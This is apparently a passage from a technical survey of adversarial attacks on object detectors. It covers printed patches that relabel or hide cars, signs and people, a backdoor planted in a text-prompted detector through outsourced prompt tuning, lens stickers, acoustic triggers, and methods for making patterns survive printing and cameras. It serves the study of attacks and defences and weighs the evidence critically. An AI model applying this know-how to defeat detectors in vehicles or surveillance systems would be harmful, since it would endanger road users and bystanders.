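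In the digital tests, the patches made the detector report between 88% and 94.6% of cars as buses, including cars filmed by cameras that had supplied no training images. Patches of random pixels had the same effect on only 4.2% to 13.3% of cars. When Shapira and colleagues collected only the candidates still labelled "car", the success rate on their main test fell from 94.6% to 55.3%, and the share of cars reported as both car and bus rose from 12.2% to 42.6%.

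The headline figure of 94.6% includes some cars that also kept a "car" box, because it and the 12.2% of double detections add up to more than 100%. At most 87.8% of the cars were detected only as a bus. The extra box might not matter to a traffic-light controller that looks only for buses, but other software could detect the contradiction.

The physical result, 95.9%, comes from two remote-controlled toy cars. Shapira and colleagues put a printed patch on each hood and filmed videos of about 80 frames as the cars drove towards the camera. A patch trained without the projection step succeeded in 68.6% of cases on the same hoods. The conditions were easier than a street at night or in rain. For a full-sized car, they published only a short demonstration video, without a success rate. The attack also worked better when the attacker knew the model. A patch computed on a small YOLOv5 model changed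 YOLOv3's label for only 9.7% of cars, although training on three YOLO versions together raised that to 77.8%.

### When the wrong label matters

A car reported as a bus is still an obstacle in the same place for a vehicle trying to avoid a collision. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (Hoory, Shapira and colleagues, 2020) counted every frame without a "car" detection as a success for its attack, but in some of those frames YOLOv2 reported a bus or a truck. The paper concluded that such an error might do little harm to an autonomous car.

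They therefore changed the loss to lower the scores for "car", "bus" and "truck" together. They showed their patches on flat screens attached to the side and back of a parked car, and switched the images by hand as a camera moved around it four metres away. Over a 90-degree arc, their best original patches prevented any "car" detection in 80% of frames, and the best new ones prevented all three vehicle labels in 72%. When YOLOv2 did report something, it was mostly a cake, a boat, a person or a traffic light.

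The 72% also includes frames in which the detector missed the car, so it does not measure mislabelling alone. The new loss excludes a few labels without targeting a particular one, which is easier than making the detector report a bus. That is enough for an attacker who only wants the detector to stop labelling the vehicle as one.

How much a label matters depends on the rule that uses it. In Shapira and colleagues' scenario, the lights change when the detector reports a bus, so the attack would succeed even though the box is correct. If the detector reports a stop sign as a person, the vehicle no longer gets the instruction to stop at the line, but it may brake for the supposed pedestrian.

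More recent attacks have changed labels to both similar and unrelated classes. In *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026) used a digital patch to change a boat's label from "boat", at a confidence of 0.91, to "cat", at 0.92. A physical patch changed a bicycle's label to "motorbike", but with a confidence of only 0.36. With a printed patch, YOLOv5 reported a bottle as a chair from the front and as a TV monitor from a slight angle. The attack only lowers the score of the original class and doesn't choose the replacement, so these examples offer little evidence that an attacker could pick an unrelated label.

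### When the patch becomes the only object

*DPatch* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) belongs in a separate category, although its results can look like mislabelling. It placed a small square, 20 or 40 pixels wide, in the corner of an image and trained it with a y′ that contained a single entry, the patch's own location with a label such as "tv". Training therefore favoured patches that made the detector report a television in the corner and nothing else.

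On Faster R-CNN, the "tv" patch reduced mAP from 75.10 to 0.98. In the published examples, the detector reported a television at the patch with a probability of at least 0.997 and missed the real objects. A similar patch aimed at "person" made YOLO report a false person at the patch and miss the horses in the picture. The attack therefore combines hiding real objects with making a false one appear, rather than relabeling the horses as people.

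Liu and colleagues found that the detectors' candidate regions were spread across the image without the patch but clustered around the corner containing it when the patch was added. The patch did not have to stay in the corner, since a version aimed at "bike" left Faster R-CNN with an mAP of 25.14 in a fixed position and 25.51 in random positions. The target label mattered much more. After the same amount of training, a patch aimed at "cow" reduced mAP to 0.38, while one aimed at "boat" left it at 33.50.

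Liu and colleagues also trained a patch without a target label. They report that it reduced mAP to 0 on both detectors, but their scores for individual classes average 2.9 on Faster R-CNN and about 3.4 on YOLO. The attack is still very effective on these images, but all the tests were digital. They moved the patch around during training but didn't rotate or resize it, so it is unclear whether a printed copy would work.

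### Moving or shrinking the box

An attacker can keep the label correct and make only the reported location wrong. In y′, only the four box values change, so the optimisation depends mainly on the position term of the loss.

A small distortion of the box can matter even when the usual scores don't count it as an error. Suppose a car 1.5 metres tall is 15 metres from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. Its box is 1,000 × 1.5 / 15 = 100 pixels tall and 200 pixels wide. If an attack shrinks the box's height and width by a fifth, software that estimates distance from the height calculates 1,000 × 1.5 / 80 = 18.75 metres, which is a quarter too far. The IoU between the small box and the true one is 0.64, so an evaluator using the common threshold of 0.5 would count the detection as correct.

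ShrinkBox is designed to cause this kind of error, but it requires tampered training data. Patches on ordinary models provide weaker evidence, often as a by-product of another attack. Liu and colleagues' "bike" patch made Faster R-CNN report the desired label within about 100,000 training steps, but the box was still in the wrong place after 200,000. They counted this as a success because they only wanted to disable the detector.

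MohajerAnsari and colleagues saw something similar when they moved their printed patch to two bottles it wasn't designed for. YOLOv5 still reported a bottle both times, at confidences of 0.41 and 0.81, but put the box in the wrong place. Neither result shows that an attacker can choose how far or in which direction a box moves, and an attack on distance estimates would need that control over many consecutive frames.

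### Backdoors change the model itself

A backdoor can produce the same wrong label as an adversarial patch, but the attacker needs access to the model's training, whereas a patch exploits a model someone else has trained.

*Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (Raj and Arora, 2026) demonstrated this on Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for the objects named in a text input. In the paper's scenario, a customer hires an outside company to adapt the model to a few hundred private images. The company keeps the original weights unchanged and trains about 200,000 extra parameters, most of them "prompts", which are strings of numbers inserted alongside the image and text inputs.

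The company trains on clean images, for which the desired output is the correct list, and on images with a small trigger pasted onto an object. For images with the trigger, the desired output keeps the object's box but replaces its class, which is the same edit to y′ as before. The optimiser now adjusts the added parameters as well as the trigger. The trigger starts at a fifth of the object's width and height and later shrinks to a tenth, or 1% of the box's area.

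On a set of vehicle photographs, the detector gave the attacker's label to 79% of the objects with a trigger, and the rates on five other datasets ranged from 75% to 100%. The customer would have little reason to suspect an attack, because the adapted model was more accurate on clean vehicle images than the unadapted one (64.9 mAP versus 61.5).

Since Raj and Arora also optimised the trigger, it might have worked partly as an ordinary adversarial patch. One of their comparisons suggests this effect was small. When they trained a trigger together with only text prompts, leaving the image side of the model unchanged, it succeeded on 8% of the vehicles.

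The trained response also depended heavily on the wording of the request. Changing the target class name from "bus" to "buses" lowered the success rate from 79% to 71%, and "omnibus" lowered it to 49%. With "a bus", the success rate fell to 4%, while accuracy on clean images dropped by only two points. Raj and Arora suspect that the prompts had overfitted to the single word, and that an attacker could probably avoid the problem by training on several phrasings.

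## Attacking a target by changing something else

An attacker who cannot tamper with a model's training or reach the target may still be able to change something else in the camera's view. Liu and colleagues' DPatch, a patch placed in the corner of an image, hid objects that it did not overlap. Such attacks are possible because a detector also uses pixels outside a box to decide what the box contains.

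### How distant pixels affect a detection

Each cell of a feature map depends on a region of the image called its receptive field. Every layer of filters combines neighbouring cells from the layer before, so this region grows with each layer. *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (Saha, Subramanya and colleagues, 2019) states that the receptive fields in the last layer of YOLO and most other fast detectors span the whole image.

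Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, give a limit on how many cells a patch can affect along each side of the feature map:

⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

Here p is the width of the patch, r is the width of the receptive field, s is the distance between the centres of neighbouring receptive fields (all in pixels), and the brackets mean round up. Suppose a patch is 100 pixels wide and the detector has a 13 × 13 grid with 32 pixels between centres. If each receptive field is 33 pixels wide, the patch can affect at most 5 cells per side, or 25 of the 169. If each is 416 pixels wide, the limit is 17 cells per side, so the patch can affect the entire grid.

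Saha and colleagues tested how much receptive fields matter by shrinking the filters in YOLOv2's later layers to a single cell. A corner patch that lowered the ordinary model's mAP by 20.6 points had no effect on the modified model, which scored 59.55 without the patch and 59.57 with it. However, the ordinary model scored 76.85 on clean images, so the change lowered clean mAP by 17.3 points. Part of that loss probably came from the smaller filters' lower capacity rather than their narrower receptive fields.

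Attention gives transformer detectors an equally wide view.

A wide view only makes this influence possible; detectors also learn which objects tend to appear together. In *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*, Cai, Xie and colleagues (2021) counted how often objects appeared together in a large photo collection and estimated a 0.46 probability of a chair appearing with a table. A detector trained on these photographs can treat a table as evidence that the blurred shape beside it is a chair. Saha and colleagues weakened such associations by pasting objects into unrelated scenes during training. The corner patch then lowered accuracy by only 5.3 points, although accuracy on clean images fell by 11. This suggests that the patch works partly by exploiting learned associations.

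### Early attacks from a distance

Lee and Kolter optimized their 2019 patch to raise YOLOv3's loss on the correct boxes, averaged over many images and random patch positions, sizes and brightness levels. The patch lowered mAP from 55.4 to 13.8 at a confidence threshold of 0.001, and from 40.9 to 7.2 at 0.5.

Lee and Kolter also found that Liu and colleagues had not restricted DPatch's pixels to valid colour values, so no printer or screen could have reproduced the patch. When they added this restriction to their own version of DPatch, mAP fell only to 39.6 at the lower threshold, slightly lower than with a random image. DPatch's near-zero scores are therefore poor evidence of what a physical patch could do.

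Lee and Kolter printed their patch on ordinary paper and showed it to a webcam. It hid several objects, including moving ones, as long as the patch stayed still. It had less effect on distant objects and failed on those detected with high confidence. They published example frames but no success rate.

Later work gives further reason to be cautious about physical patches. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) describes a test in which researchers put printed patches on a jeep and on the ground along its route, then filmed them from a drone. The researchers found no frame in which the patches worked as intended. *Suppress with a Patch* (2022) controls for the effect of simply covering part of the image by measuring success against the same image with a plain white patch. In the paper's published example, the white patch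 did not disturb the detections.

Saha and colleagues wanted to hide one class of object without affecting the others. They placed a patch covering less than 6% of the image in the top left corner and tested it only on images in which it didn't overlap any object of the chosen class. Patches computed for individual images reduced mean average precision from 76.04 to 55.42, whereas it was 76.33 with a white patch. Reusable patches, one for each class, did about as well on new images, but the results varied greatly by class. Average precision fell from 79.25 to 29.66 for aeroplanes, from 75.41 to 65.2 for people, and hardly at all for dining tables.

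The paper calls this a "blindness" attack, which is too strong a word for most of these classes. But it counted detections with a confidence as low as 0.005, so an operator using a higher threshold might lose more objects than the mAP suggests.

Cai and colleagues used context to change an object's label. To make a detector report a bird as a table, for example, their attack also tries to make it report a second bird as a chair, or a nearby chair that doesn't exist. They call these additional objects helpers. They computed the changes on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, then tested them on other detectors. The table shows how often the target received the intended label in one set of photographs, with pixel changes of up to 20 brightness steps.

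| Detector | No helpers | Random helpers | Helpers chosen from context |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 24.0% | 31.0% | 35.2% |
| DETR | 14.4% | 28.0% | 34.0% |
| Deformable DETR | 37.6% | 52.6% | 58.4% |

Random helpers also produced most of the improvement. On COCO photographs with the same limit, they did about as well as chosen ones against DETR (20.2% and 20.0%). Part of the gain may come from repeated attempts, since the attack adds one helper at a time and stops as soon as the unknown detector makes the desired error. Cai and colleagues also changed pixels throughout the image, including on the target, so their results don't show that altering the surroundings alone is enough.

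*Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (2022) deals with systems that check whether the reported objects normally appear together. An attack on such a system succeeds only if the target gets the chosen label and the check finds no inconsistency. Helper objects that plausibly appear with the chosen label could also get the attack past this check.

### Changing one object to disrupt another

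Li and Shafto studied whether an attacker could disrupt the detection of one chosen object by altering only a different object, which would hide the purpose of the attack. They call this an intent obfuscating attack. In their opening example, someone puts an adversarial patch on a bench beside a road. The patch makes a self-driving car miss a stop sign and hit a pedestrian, and the culprit claims the patch is art.

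For each COCO photograph, they randomly chose two correctly detected objects whose boxes did not overlap, one as the target and the other to alter. They used the iterative calculation described earlier, but allowed changes only inside the second object's box.

The experiments covered a hiding attack, a mislabelling attack with a random new class, and an untargeted attack, which was scored only on whether it disrupted the target. Each attack was tested on YOLOv3, SSD, RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN with 10, 50, 100 and 200 steps, and with 4,000 images for every combination.

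All three attacks succeeded at least sometimes on every detector, but their success rates differed widely. After 200 steps, the odds of hiding a target from Faster R-CNN were about a tenth of the odds for YOLOv3. Hiding was easier than mislabelling on all five models, and more steps always made the attacks more successful.

Li and Shafto then found that an attack was more likely to succeed when the detector had low confidence in the target and when the target was close to the altered object. Both effects held in all 15 combinations of detector and attack. A larger altered object also helped in every combination except mislabelling on Faster R-CNN. They had expected attacks to work better on classes that the detector generally finds less accurately, but the results were mixed.

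A real attacker would choose a favourable scene, so they ran a second experiment with three conditions:

- The target's confidence was below 0.5.
- The altered object's box covered more than 25% of the image.
- The gap between the two boxes was less than 25% of the way across the image.

When all three conditions held, the hiding and mislabelling attacks succeeded in more than 90% of cases on YOLOv3 and more than 70% on SSD. The untargeted attack succeeded in more than 60% of cases on RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN. Each combination was tested on 200 images, so the margin of error is about 4 percentage points at 90% and 7 at 60%.

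The first condition makes these rates look more alarming than they are. Li and Shafto used a detection threshold of 0.3, so these targets all had confidences between 0.3 and 0.5. A system with the common threshold of 0.5 would have missed them without any attack.

### Altering an arbitrary region

In a third experiment, Li and Shafto altered a square region beside a randomly chosen target rather than altering a particular object. The squares measured 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the image's width or height, and the gap to the target ranged from 1% to 20%. With large squares close to the target, the hiding attack succeeded nearly every time on YOLOv3 and SSD, and the untargeted attack succeeded in more than 25% of cases on the other three detectors.

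These targets did not need to have low confidence, so the result is stronger evidence that pixels outside an object can hide it. But the squares were large. In a square photograph, a square 50% as wide as the picture covers a quarter of it, and one 70% as wide covers almost half.

They pooled the data from this experiment and the first to compare altering an object with altering an arbitrary region of the same size at the same distance. Altering an object worked significantly less well in 11 of the 15 combinations. For hiding attacks on Cascade R-CNN, it cut the odds of success by more than half. On SSD, however, altering an object worked better for hiding and made no clear difference to the other two attacks.

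Li and Shafto don't explain why objects were generally less useful. The reason may be that the desired list still includes the altered object, so the attack has to disrupt the target while keeping the altered object detectable. The comparison is also flawed because the squares were always lined up with the target's centre and the objects were not. The largest squares may well have covered other objects too, so Li and Shafto's label for these regions, "non-object", is not quite accurate.

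### How far the results apply

All of these attacks were digital, and the attacker had full access to the model. Li and Shafto computed a separate pattern for each photograph, but a sticker on a bench would have to work from many distances and angles as a car approached. Li and Shafto also changed every pixel in the altered object's rectangular box, which usually includes some background.

The main experiments let pixels change to any valid colour, so the altered object could look very different from the original and arouse suspicion. Li and Shafto repeated the tests with pixel changes limited to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and report only slightly lower success rates. The attack therefore did not need a visible pattern, but such small changes would be harder to preserve in print.

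They recommend two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN as a defence, saying these were more robust than YOLOv3 and SSD against all three attacks. Their data do not fully support this claim, because the untargeted attack in the first experiment worked about equally well on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3.

The number of stages may not explain the other differences either. RetinaNet has one stage but resisted the hiding and mislabelling attacks as well as the two-stage models did. Li and Shafto credit its training loss, but RetinaNet also used the same feature extractor as the two-stage models, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN. This was a ResNet-50 with a feature pyramid, which combines information at several scales. YOLOv3 and SSD used different feature extractors. A fair test would keep the feature extractor the same and change only the number of stages.

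All five detectors date from 2018 or earlier, and their clean mAP on COCO ranged from 29.5 to 40.3. Jayasundara and colleagues' 2026 attack on attention worked against stronger models, but the attacker could change the whole image. Neither their tests nor Cai and colleagues' results on DETR show how well the attack would work if the target's own pixels had to stay unchanged.

### Could the attacker deny the purpose?

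Li and Shafto argue that such an attack would give the culprit "plausible deniability", because the pattern is on one object and the error affects another. They say that criminal prosecution requires proof of malicious intent, and that established cybersecurity laws, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, do not explicitly address attacks on machine learning. They believe this leaves hardly any legal protection.

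The argument is plausible for an investigator who sees only the bench. Someone who doesn't know that a distant pattern can affect a detector might never connect the pattern with the missed sign, and even an expert might struggle to tell which object the attacker was targeting.

But courts commonly infer intent from circumstances, so it rarely has to be visible in the object itself. Computing such a pattern could leave code, a copy of the detector and photographs of the junction on the attacker's computer. Investigators with access to the car's detector could also test the pattern on recorded footage. If the pattern reliably hid the stop sign while the detector still found nearby cars and people, that selectivity would suggest a purpose. Many offences also don't require malicious intent, because recklessness or negligence is enough.

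The conditions that make the attack work also make it harder to deny. A large pattern close to the stop sign is more effective than a small one further away, but also more suspicious. Altering an ordinary object is easier to excuse than altering an arbitrary region, but usually less likely to succeed. Li and Shafto's experiments show that one object can disrupt the detection of another. The claim about deniability remains untested because they did not ask people whether the altered images looked innocent.

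### Attacking the camera

An attacker can also alter the camera instead of the scene. In *The Translucent Patch*, Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2021) designed a transparent sticker for the camera's lens, with faint coloured spots that tint parts of every frame. They optimised the spots' positions, sizes and colours to lower YOLOv5's confidence in stop signs while preserving its detections of other objects.

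The sticker can tint the target's own pixels in the image without touching the real sign, so this attack doesn't need to exploit context. It requires physical access to the lens, which Zolfi and colleagues suggest an attacker could get through the supply chain.

They tested the printed sticker on a webcam that filmed driving videos on a computer screen.

| Sticker on the lens | Stop signs missed | Other objects missed |
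|---|---|---|
| Optimised spots | 42.27% | 21.54% |
| Random spots | 20.57% | 19.27% |
| Plain red film | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| Plain cyan film | 98.9% | 81.6% |

Random spots alone caused the detector to miss about a fifth of the signs, so the optimisation accounts for roughly half of the headline figure. The main advantage of the optimised spots over plain film was selectivity, because a camera that misses four-fifths of everything is obviously faulty. In most scenes, the detector still found the stop sign eventually, but very late.

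Zolfi and colleagues also put plain coloured films over the front camera of a Tesla Model X. With a red film, the car's driver-assistance system failed to detect a stop sign, and with a cyan film, it displayed a red traffic light as green. The researchers did not use the optimised sticker in these demonstrations or report a success rate, so the results show only that tinting a lens can mislead a commercial system.

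*TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2023) combined a printed patch with sound aimed at the camera. Many cameras use motion sensors to steady the image. Certain sounds can make these sensors register movement when there is none, and the camera blurs the picture by compensating for it. Zhu and colleagues trained the patch to cause an error when this particular blur was present but have no effect in clear images, so other cars could pass it unaffected.

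In simulation, a trial counted as successful only if the patch caused the intended error with the blur and left the detection unchanged without it. Across three detectors, the average success rate was 88.4% for hiding an object and 91.9% for creating a false one. Blur in other directions or of lower strength triggered the patch 1% of the time on average.

The researchers then drove a small autonomous vehicle towards printed patches on closed roads. A smartphone on the vehicle recorded the drive, and the detector processed the recordings on a server. Hiding an object succeeded in 100% of frames and creating a false one in 86.4%, but both figures cover only the best 150 consecutive frames, not the whole drive. The attacks worked at a range of up to about 6 metres.

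In the hiding tests, the patch was on the stop sign, so only the trigger was separate from the target. In the tests that created false objects, the patch was on a separate board. For an attacker worried about proof of intent, the main advantage is that an investigator who later photographed the patch with an ordinary camera would probably find that it did nothing. However, the attack also needs a sound transmitter in the car, in a following vehicle or at the roadside, which would be much harder to pass off as art than the patch.

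## Making a pattern work when printed and photographed

The detector receives a photograph of a printed patch, which always differs from the pattern the attacker computed. Printers can't reproduce every colour that a screen can show, and sun, shade and glossy paper shift the colours further. The pattern looks narrower from the side, and on clothing it also folds. Movement blurs it. If someone wearing the pattern walks across the view at 1.5 metres per second, an exposure of 1/100 second smears every detail over 1.5 centimetres. The camera then corrects the colours, removes noise, sharpens edges and compresses the image. Cameras differ in how they do this, and *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) cites earlier work in which such differences strongly affected attacks on person detectors.

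Printing alone changes a pattern's colours a lot. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and compared the result with the colours they had requested. The median difference was 14.4 on a standard scale where people can barely see a difference of 1. Average colourfulness fell by 46%.

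### Simulating the print and the camera

The usual remedy is to simulate these changes while computing the pattern. Most methods minimise some version of

E[ L(t(x, ξ)) ] + α · NPS(ξ) + β · TV(ξ)

- ξ is the pattern, and x is a training image.
- t is a random transformation. It places the pattern in the image and varies its size, angle, brightness, blur and so on.
- L is the attack's loss, which is low when the attack succeeds.
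- E is the average over all images and transformations.
- NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that the printer cannot reproduce.
- TV, total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels.
- α and β set the weight of the two penalties.

Minimising this average is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Athalye and colleagues introduced it for image classifiers, and Chen and colleagues used it for their printed stop signs. At each step, the optimiser draws a few random images, as it does for universal patches, and also draws random transformations. The finished pattern should then still work under any change similar to the simulated ones.

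A pattern that has to work in every case works less well in each one than a pattern made for that case. Shrestha and colleagues measured part of this loss on a segmentation model, which labels each pixel instead of drawing boxes. They placed square patches on vehicles in 24 simulated aerial images. When they computed a separate patch for each image, the model lost 47% of the vehicle pixels that the patch didn't cover. With a single patch trained on 855 views, it lost only 6.5%. Neither kind of patch had to survive printing, so the difference comes from having to work on many images.

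Adding more kinds of transformation doesn't clearly help. Woo and Lee trained patches against a YOLOv3 model that finds cars from above, with and without simulated rain, fog, snow and changes of light. They conclude that training with weather made the patches weaker, because objectness fell less in all six comparisons. But mAP under attack was also lower in all six, which suggests the patches were stronger. For a patch on the car's roof, training with weather reduced the average drop in objectness from 72.59% to 53.76%, yet it also reduced mAP under attack from 5.98 to 4.10.

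### Penalties for colour and fine detail

A common form of the printability penalty is

NPS(ξ) = Σₚ min over c of |ξₚ − c|

where ξₚ is the colour of pixel p and c runs through a list of printable colours. Each pixel pays for its distance to the nearest one. Suppose a pixel has red, green and blue values of (0.10, 0.90, 0.20), and the nearest printable green is (0.25, 0.65, 0.30). The pixel adds 0.31 to the penalty. This keeps the print close to the computed pattern but rules out some colours that might have worked better.

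Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, found the penalty for unprintable colours hard to weight, and hard to optimise because its slope changes abruptly wherever the nearest printable colour changes. They replaced it with a simulation of the printer. They printed 960 colour samples, fitted a formula that predicts each printed colour from the requested one, and applied the formula to the pattern before every detection. The pattern could then use any colour during optimisation, but the detector always received the predicted printed version.

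Yan and colleagues use a cruder rule for their pedestrian patch. Its main colour term is (μ − 0.5)², where μ is the average of all colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. They say this prevents extreme brightness, but it limits only the average brightness. For a patch that is half pure black and half pure white, μ is 0.5 and the term is zero.

Total variation is

TV(ξ) = Σ √[ (ξᵢ,ⱼ − ξᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (ξᵢ,ⱼ − ξᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)² ]

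where i and j count the pattern's rows and columns. It mainly discourages rapid alternation. In a row of ten pixels, one change from black to white costs 1, whether it is abrupt or gradual, while alternating black and white pixels cost 9. A smooth pattern survives blur and shrinking better, but too much smoothing removes the pattern itself. Woo and Lee varied the weight for strips placed around a car:

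| Weight of TV | Average drop in objectness |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33.18% |
| 1 | 80.79% |
| 2.5 | 79.37% |
| 5.5 | 72.54% |
| 20 | 53.52% |
| 40 | 47.19% |

At a weight of 40, the strips were almost a single colour. Woo and Lee attribute the poor result at 0 to the strips lacking the regular structure needed for physical use, but the test was digital. A more likely reason is that their software resized and rotated the strips before each detection, which already averaged away fine detail.

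### How much detail reaches the detector

An object of length L at distance d spans f · L / d pixels, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 2-centimetre detail at 30 metres spans 1,000 × 0.02 / 30 = 0.67 of a pixel. The sensor blends the detail with its surroundings, whatever colours are chosen. A square patch 40 centimetres wide spans about 13 pixels at this distance, so the camera records at most a 13 × 13 grid of colours from it.

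Detectors often shrink the image as well. If the camera's frame is 1,920 pixels wide and the detector's input is 416 pixels wide, the 2-centimetre detail covers 0.14 of a pixel after shrinking and the whole patch covers about 3 pixels. At 3 metres, the same detail covers 1.4 pixels and the patch covers 29.

Yan and colleagues tested a printed patch 24 centimetres wide at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, and describe 1.5 metres as a typical far range for surveillance. With the example camera, the patch is 160 pixels wide at 1.5 metres but only 8 at 30 metres. Their success rates are therefore weak evidence of how well the patch would work against a camera across a street.

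In Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, each camera pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground and a 2-metre decal is 256 cells wide, so about seven cells in each direction merge into one pixel. With the camera directly overhead, the decal disrupted the segmentation model in 69.1% of cases at 19 to 30 metres, but in only 3.6% at 50 to 63 metres.

### Patterns on clothing

Thys and colleagues used a flat board for their patch, which was designed to hide a person from the detector. Xu and colleagues recomputed that patch on their own training videos, printed it on a T-shirt and filmed people walking in it. YOLOv2 missed the wearer in only 18% of frames.

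To include the folds in the simulation, they first filmed a person moving in a T-shirt with a printed checkerboard. Software located up to 128 corners of the board in each frame, and the differences between frames showed how the cloth had deformed. They described each deformation with a thin plate spline, a formula for bending a flat sheet smoothly through given points. It moves a point p with coordinates (φ, ψ) by

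Δ(p) = a₀ + a₁φ + a₂ψ + Σᵢ cᵢ U(|pᵢ − p|), with U(r) = r² log r

once for the horizontal direction and once for the vertical. The terms with a shift, stretch or tilt the whole sheet. The sum bends it around the checkerboard corners pᵢ, and the a and c values follow from the measured movement of those corners.

During training, they bent the pattern with one of these deformations, converted its colours to their printed equivalents and placed it on the person. They then varied the person's size, angle, blur and contrast, and finally the brightness of the whole scene. For YOLOv2, the optimiser lowered the highest score of any person box. For Faster R-CNN, it pushed the classification of all boxes towards "background".

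A frame counted as a success if the detector missed the wearer but found a person in ordinary clothes beside them. The table compares the simulated shirts with printed ones.

| Detector | Pattern | Digital | Printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | Thys and colleagues' method | 24% | 18% |
| YOLOv2 | without the cloth model | 48% | 37% |
| YOLOv2 | with the cloth model | 74% | 57% |
| Faster R-CNN | Thys and colleagues' method | 22% | 14% |
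| Faster R-CNN | without the cloth model | 34% | 26% |
| Faster R-CNN | with the cloth model | 61% | 47% |

The cloth model raised both the digital and the printed success rates. With or without it, the printed shirt kept about three-quarters of its digital rate, so most of the remaining loss probably has causes other than folds. Xu and colleagues put the drop at around 10% in every setting. That fits the indoor videos, where the success rate against YOLOv2 was 64%, compared with 74% digitally, but outdoors it was 47%.

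They also set the confidence threshold at 0.7, which makes hiding easier. The shirt worked well up to about 4 metres away and 20 degrees from the front. Success fell sharply at 30 degrees, where part of the pattern was out of view, and beyond 7 metres the camera no longer showed the pattern clearly. YOLOv2 missed people wearing the shirt in 63% of frames when they ran in place, but in only 32% when they sat and hid part of the shirt.

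The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes how researchers at Facebook made an "invisibility cloak" by printing a patch into the design of a T-shirt, which fooled many detectors.

A repeating texture helps a pattern work from different viewing angles. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes AdvTexture, a 2022 method that computes a pattern that can be tiled over a whole length of cloth. A tailor can cut clothes from any part of the cloth, and the camera sees some of the pattern from every side. This makes the optimisation harder, because every section of the cloth has to be effective. For rigid surfaces such as car bodies, attackers instead use three-dimensional rendering, which the next section covers.

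### Patterns that look ordinary

Most of these patterns are garish, so a guard would notice them. One solution, the naturalistic patch of 2021, uses a generative model, which is a network trained to produce realistic pictures. The attacker adjusts the model's input, rather than the pixels themselves, until the resulting picture hides the wearer from the detector. Because the model generates every candidate, the final patch still looks like a picture of something recognizable.

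Yan and colleagues compared this naturalistic patch with that of Thys and colleagues in a digital test on eight detectors. They counted the detections on the unaltered images as correct, so the starting mAP was 100. The naturalistic patch was weaker on all eight, but how much effectiveness it gave up to look natural varied a great deal with the detector. On YOLOv3 it lowered the mAP to 34.93, against 13.89 for the other patch, while on Faster R-CNN the figures were 42.47 and 39.41.

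A pattern can also imitate something people expect to see. Li and colleagues describe AdvCaT, which makes the texture of clothing look like a typical camouflage print. In *Natural AE* (2020), Xue, Yuan and colleagues made printed road signs look worn by rain and sun. They limited where and how strongly the sign could change and added a term that favoured changes resembling real dirt and wear. By their measure, the changes were less than a third as large as the largest in earlier work. They report success rates of up to 73.33% indoors and 82.22% outdoors when photographs of the printed signs were tested on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2.

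### When the best digital attack is not the best printed one

Printing can also change which attack works best. In Woo and Lee's digital test, strips around a car lowered objectness by 85.51% on average, and a patch on the roof lowered it by 72.59%. In videos filmed from about 40 metres above a street, the printed roof patch lowered average objectness by 66% to 80%, but the printed strips lowered it by only 57% on one car and 25% on another.

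Woo and Lee suggest that the roof patch moves with the car, while the strips' effect depends on their exact position relative to the car. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. In videos of a car park from 60 metres, the roof patch's ratio ranged from 0.208 to 0.746. They did not print a random pattern for comparison, and in the digital test a random roof patch had lowered objectness by 29%. The caption of their table of printed results also cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so the measurements may not be new.

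### Decals that a printer can produce

Shrestha and colleagues went furthest in building the physical limits into the calculation. They simulated a square decal on the flat top of a vehicle seen by a drone, and tested it on 2,534 views of three vehicles that they had not used in training. The attacker could inspect one segmentation model, SegFormer-B0, and one detector, RetinaNet. They defined five levels of realism, each of which keeps the constraints of the level before:

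| Level | Added constraint |
|---|---|
| 0 | none: any colour in each of 256 × 256 cells |
| 1 | no detail too fine for the camera |
| 2 | smooth areas between the edges of a reference design |
| 3 | only colours from a fixed set of inks |
| 4 | colours close to the reference design, an ordinary cargo marking |

The smoothness penalty at level 2 is the average of |∇ξ| · exp(−|∇a| / 0.10), where a is the reference design and ∇ measures how quickly the colour changes from one cell to the next. Where the reference design is flat, the exponential factor is 1 and the penalty applies in full. Where the design has an edge with a change of 0.5, the factor is 0.007, so the decal can also have an edge there with almost no penalty.

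For the inks, they use a soft version of the distance to the nearest colour:

−b · log Σₖ exp(−ΔE(ξ, cₖ) / b)

Here ΔE is the perceived difference between a cell's colour and ink cₖ, and b is 0.25. This version of the minimum pulls a cell towards its nearest ink and, to some extent, its second-nearest, so a cell between two inks can still switch. An ordinary minimum pulls it only towards the nearest. The software then changes every cell's colour to that of an available ink.

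Applying all the constraints together made the attack less successful. With a 1.2-metre decal, the success rate on SegFormer-B0 fell from 4.2% at level 0 to 0.1% at level 4, as the number of values the optimiser could choose dropped from 196,608 to 378. With a 2-metre decal seen from nearly overhead, it fell from 55.5% to 22.3%, although the constrained decal had twice as many training steps. Shrestha and colleagues do not report how much each level contributed to the drop. In a short trial of all five levels, the success rate peaked at level 2, but they reject this result because 400 steps were too few to train the less constrained decals.

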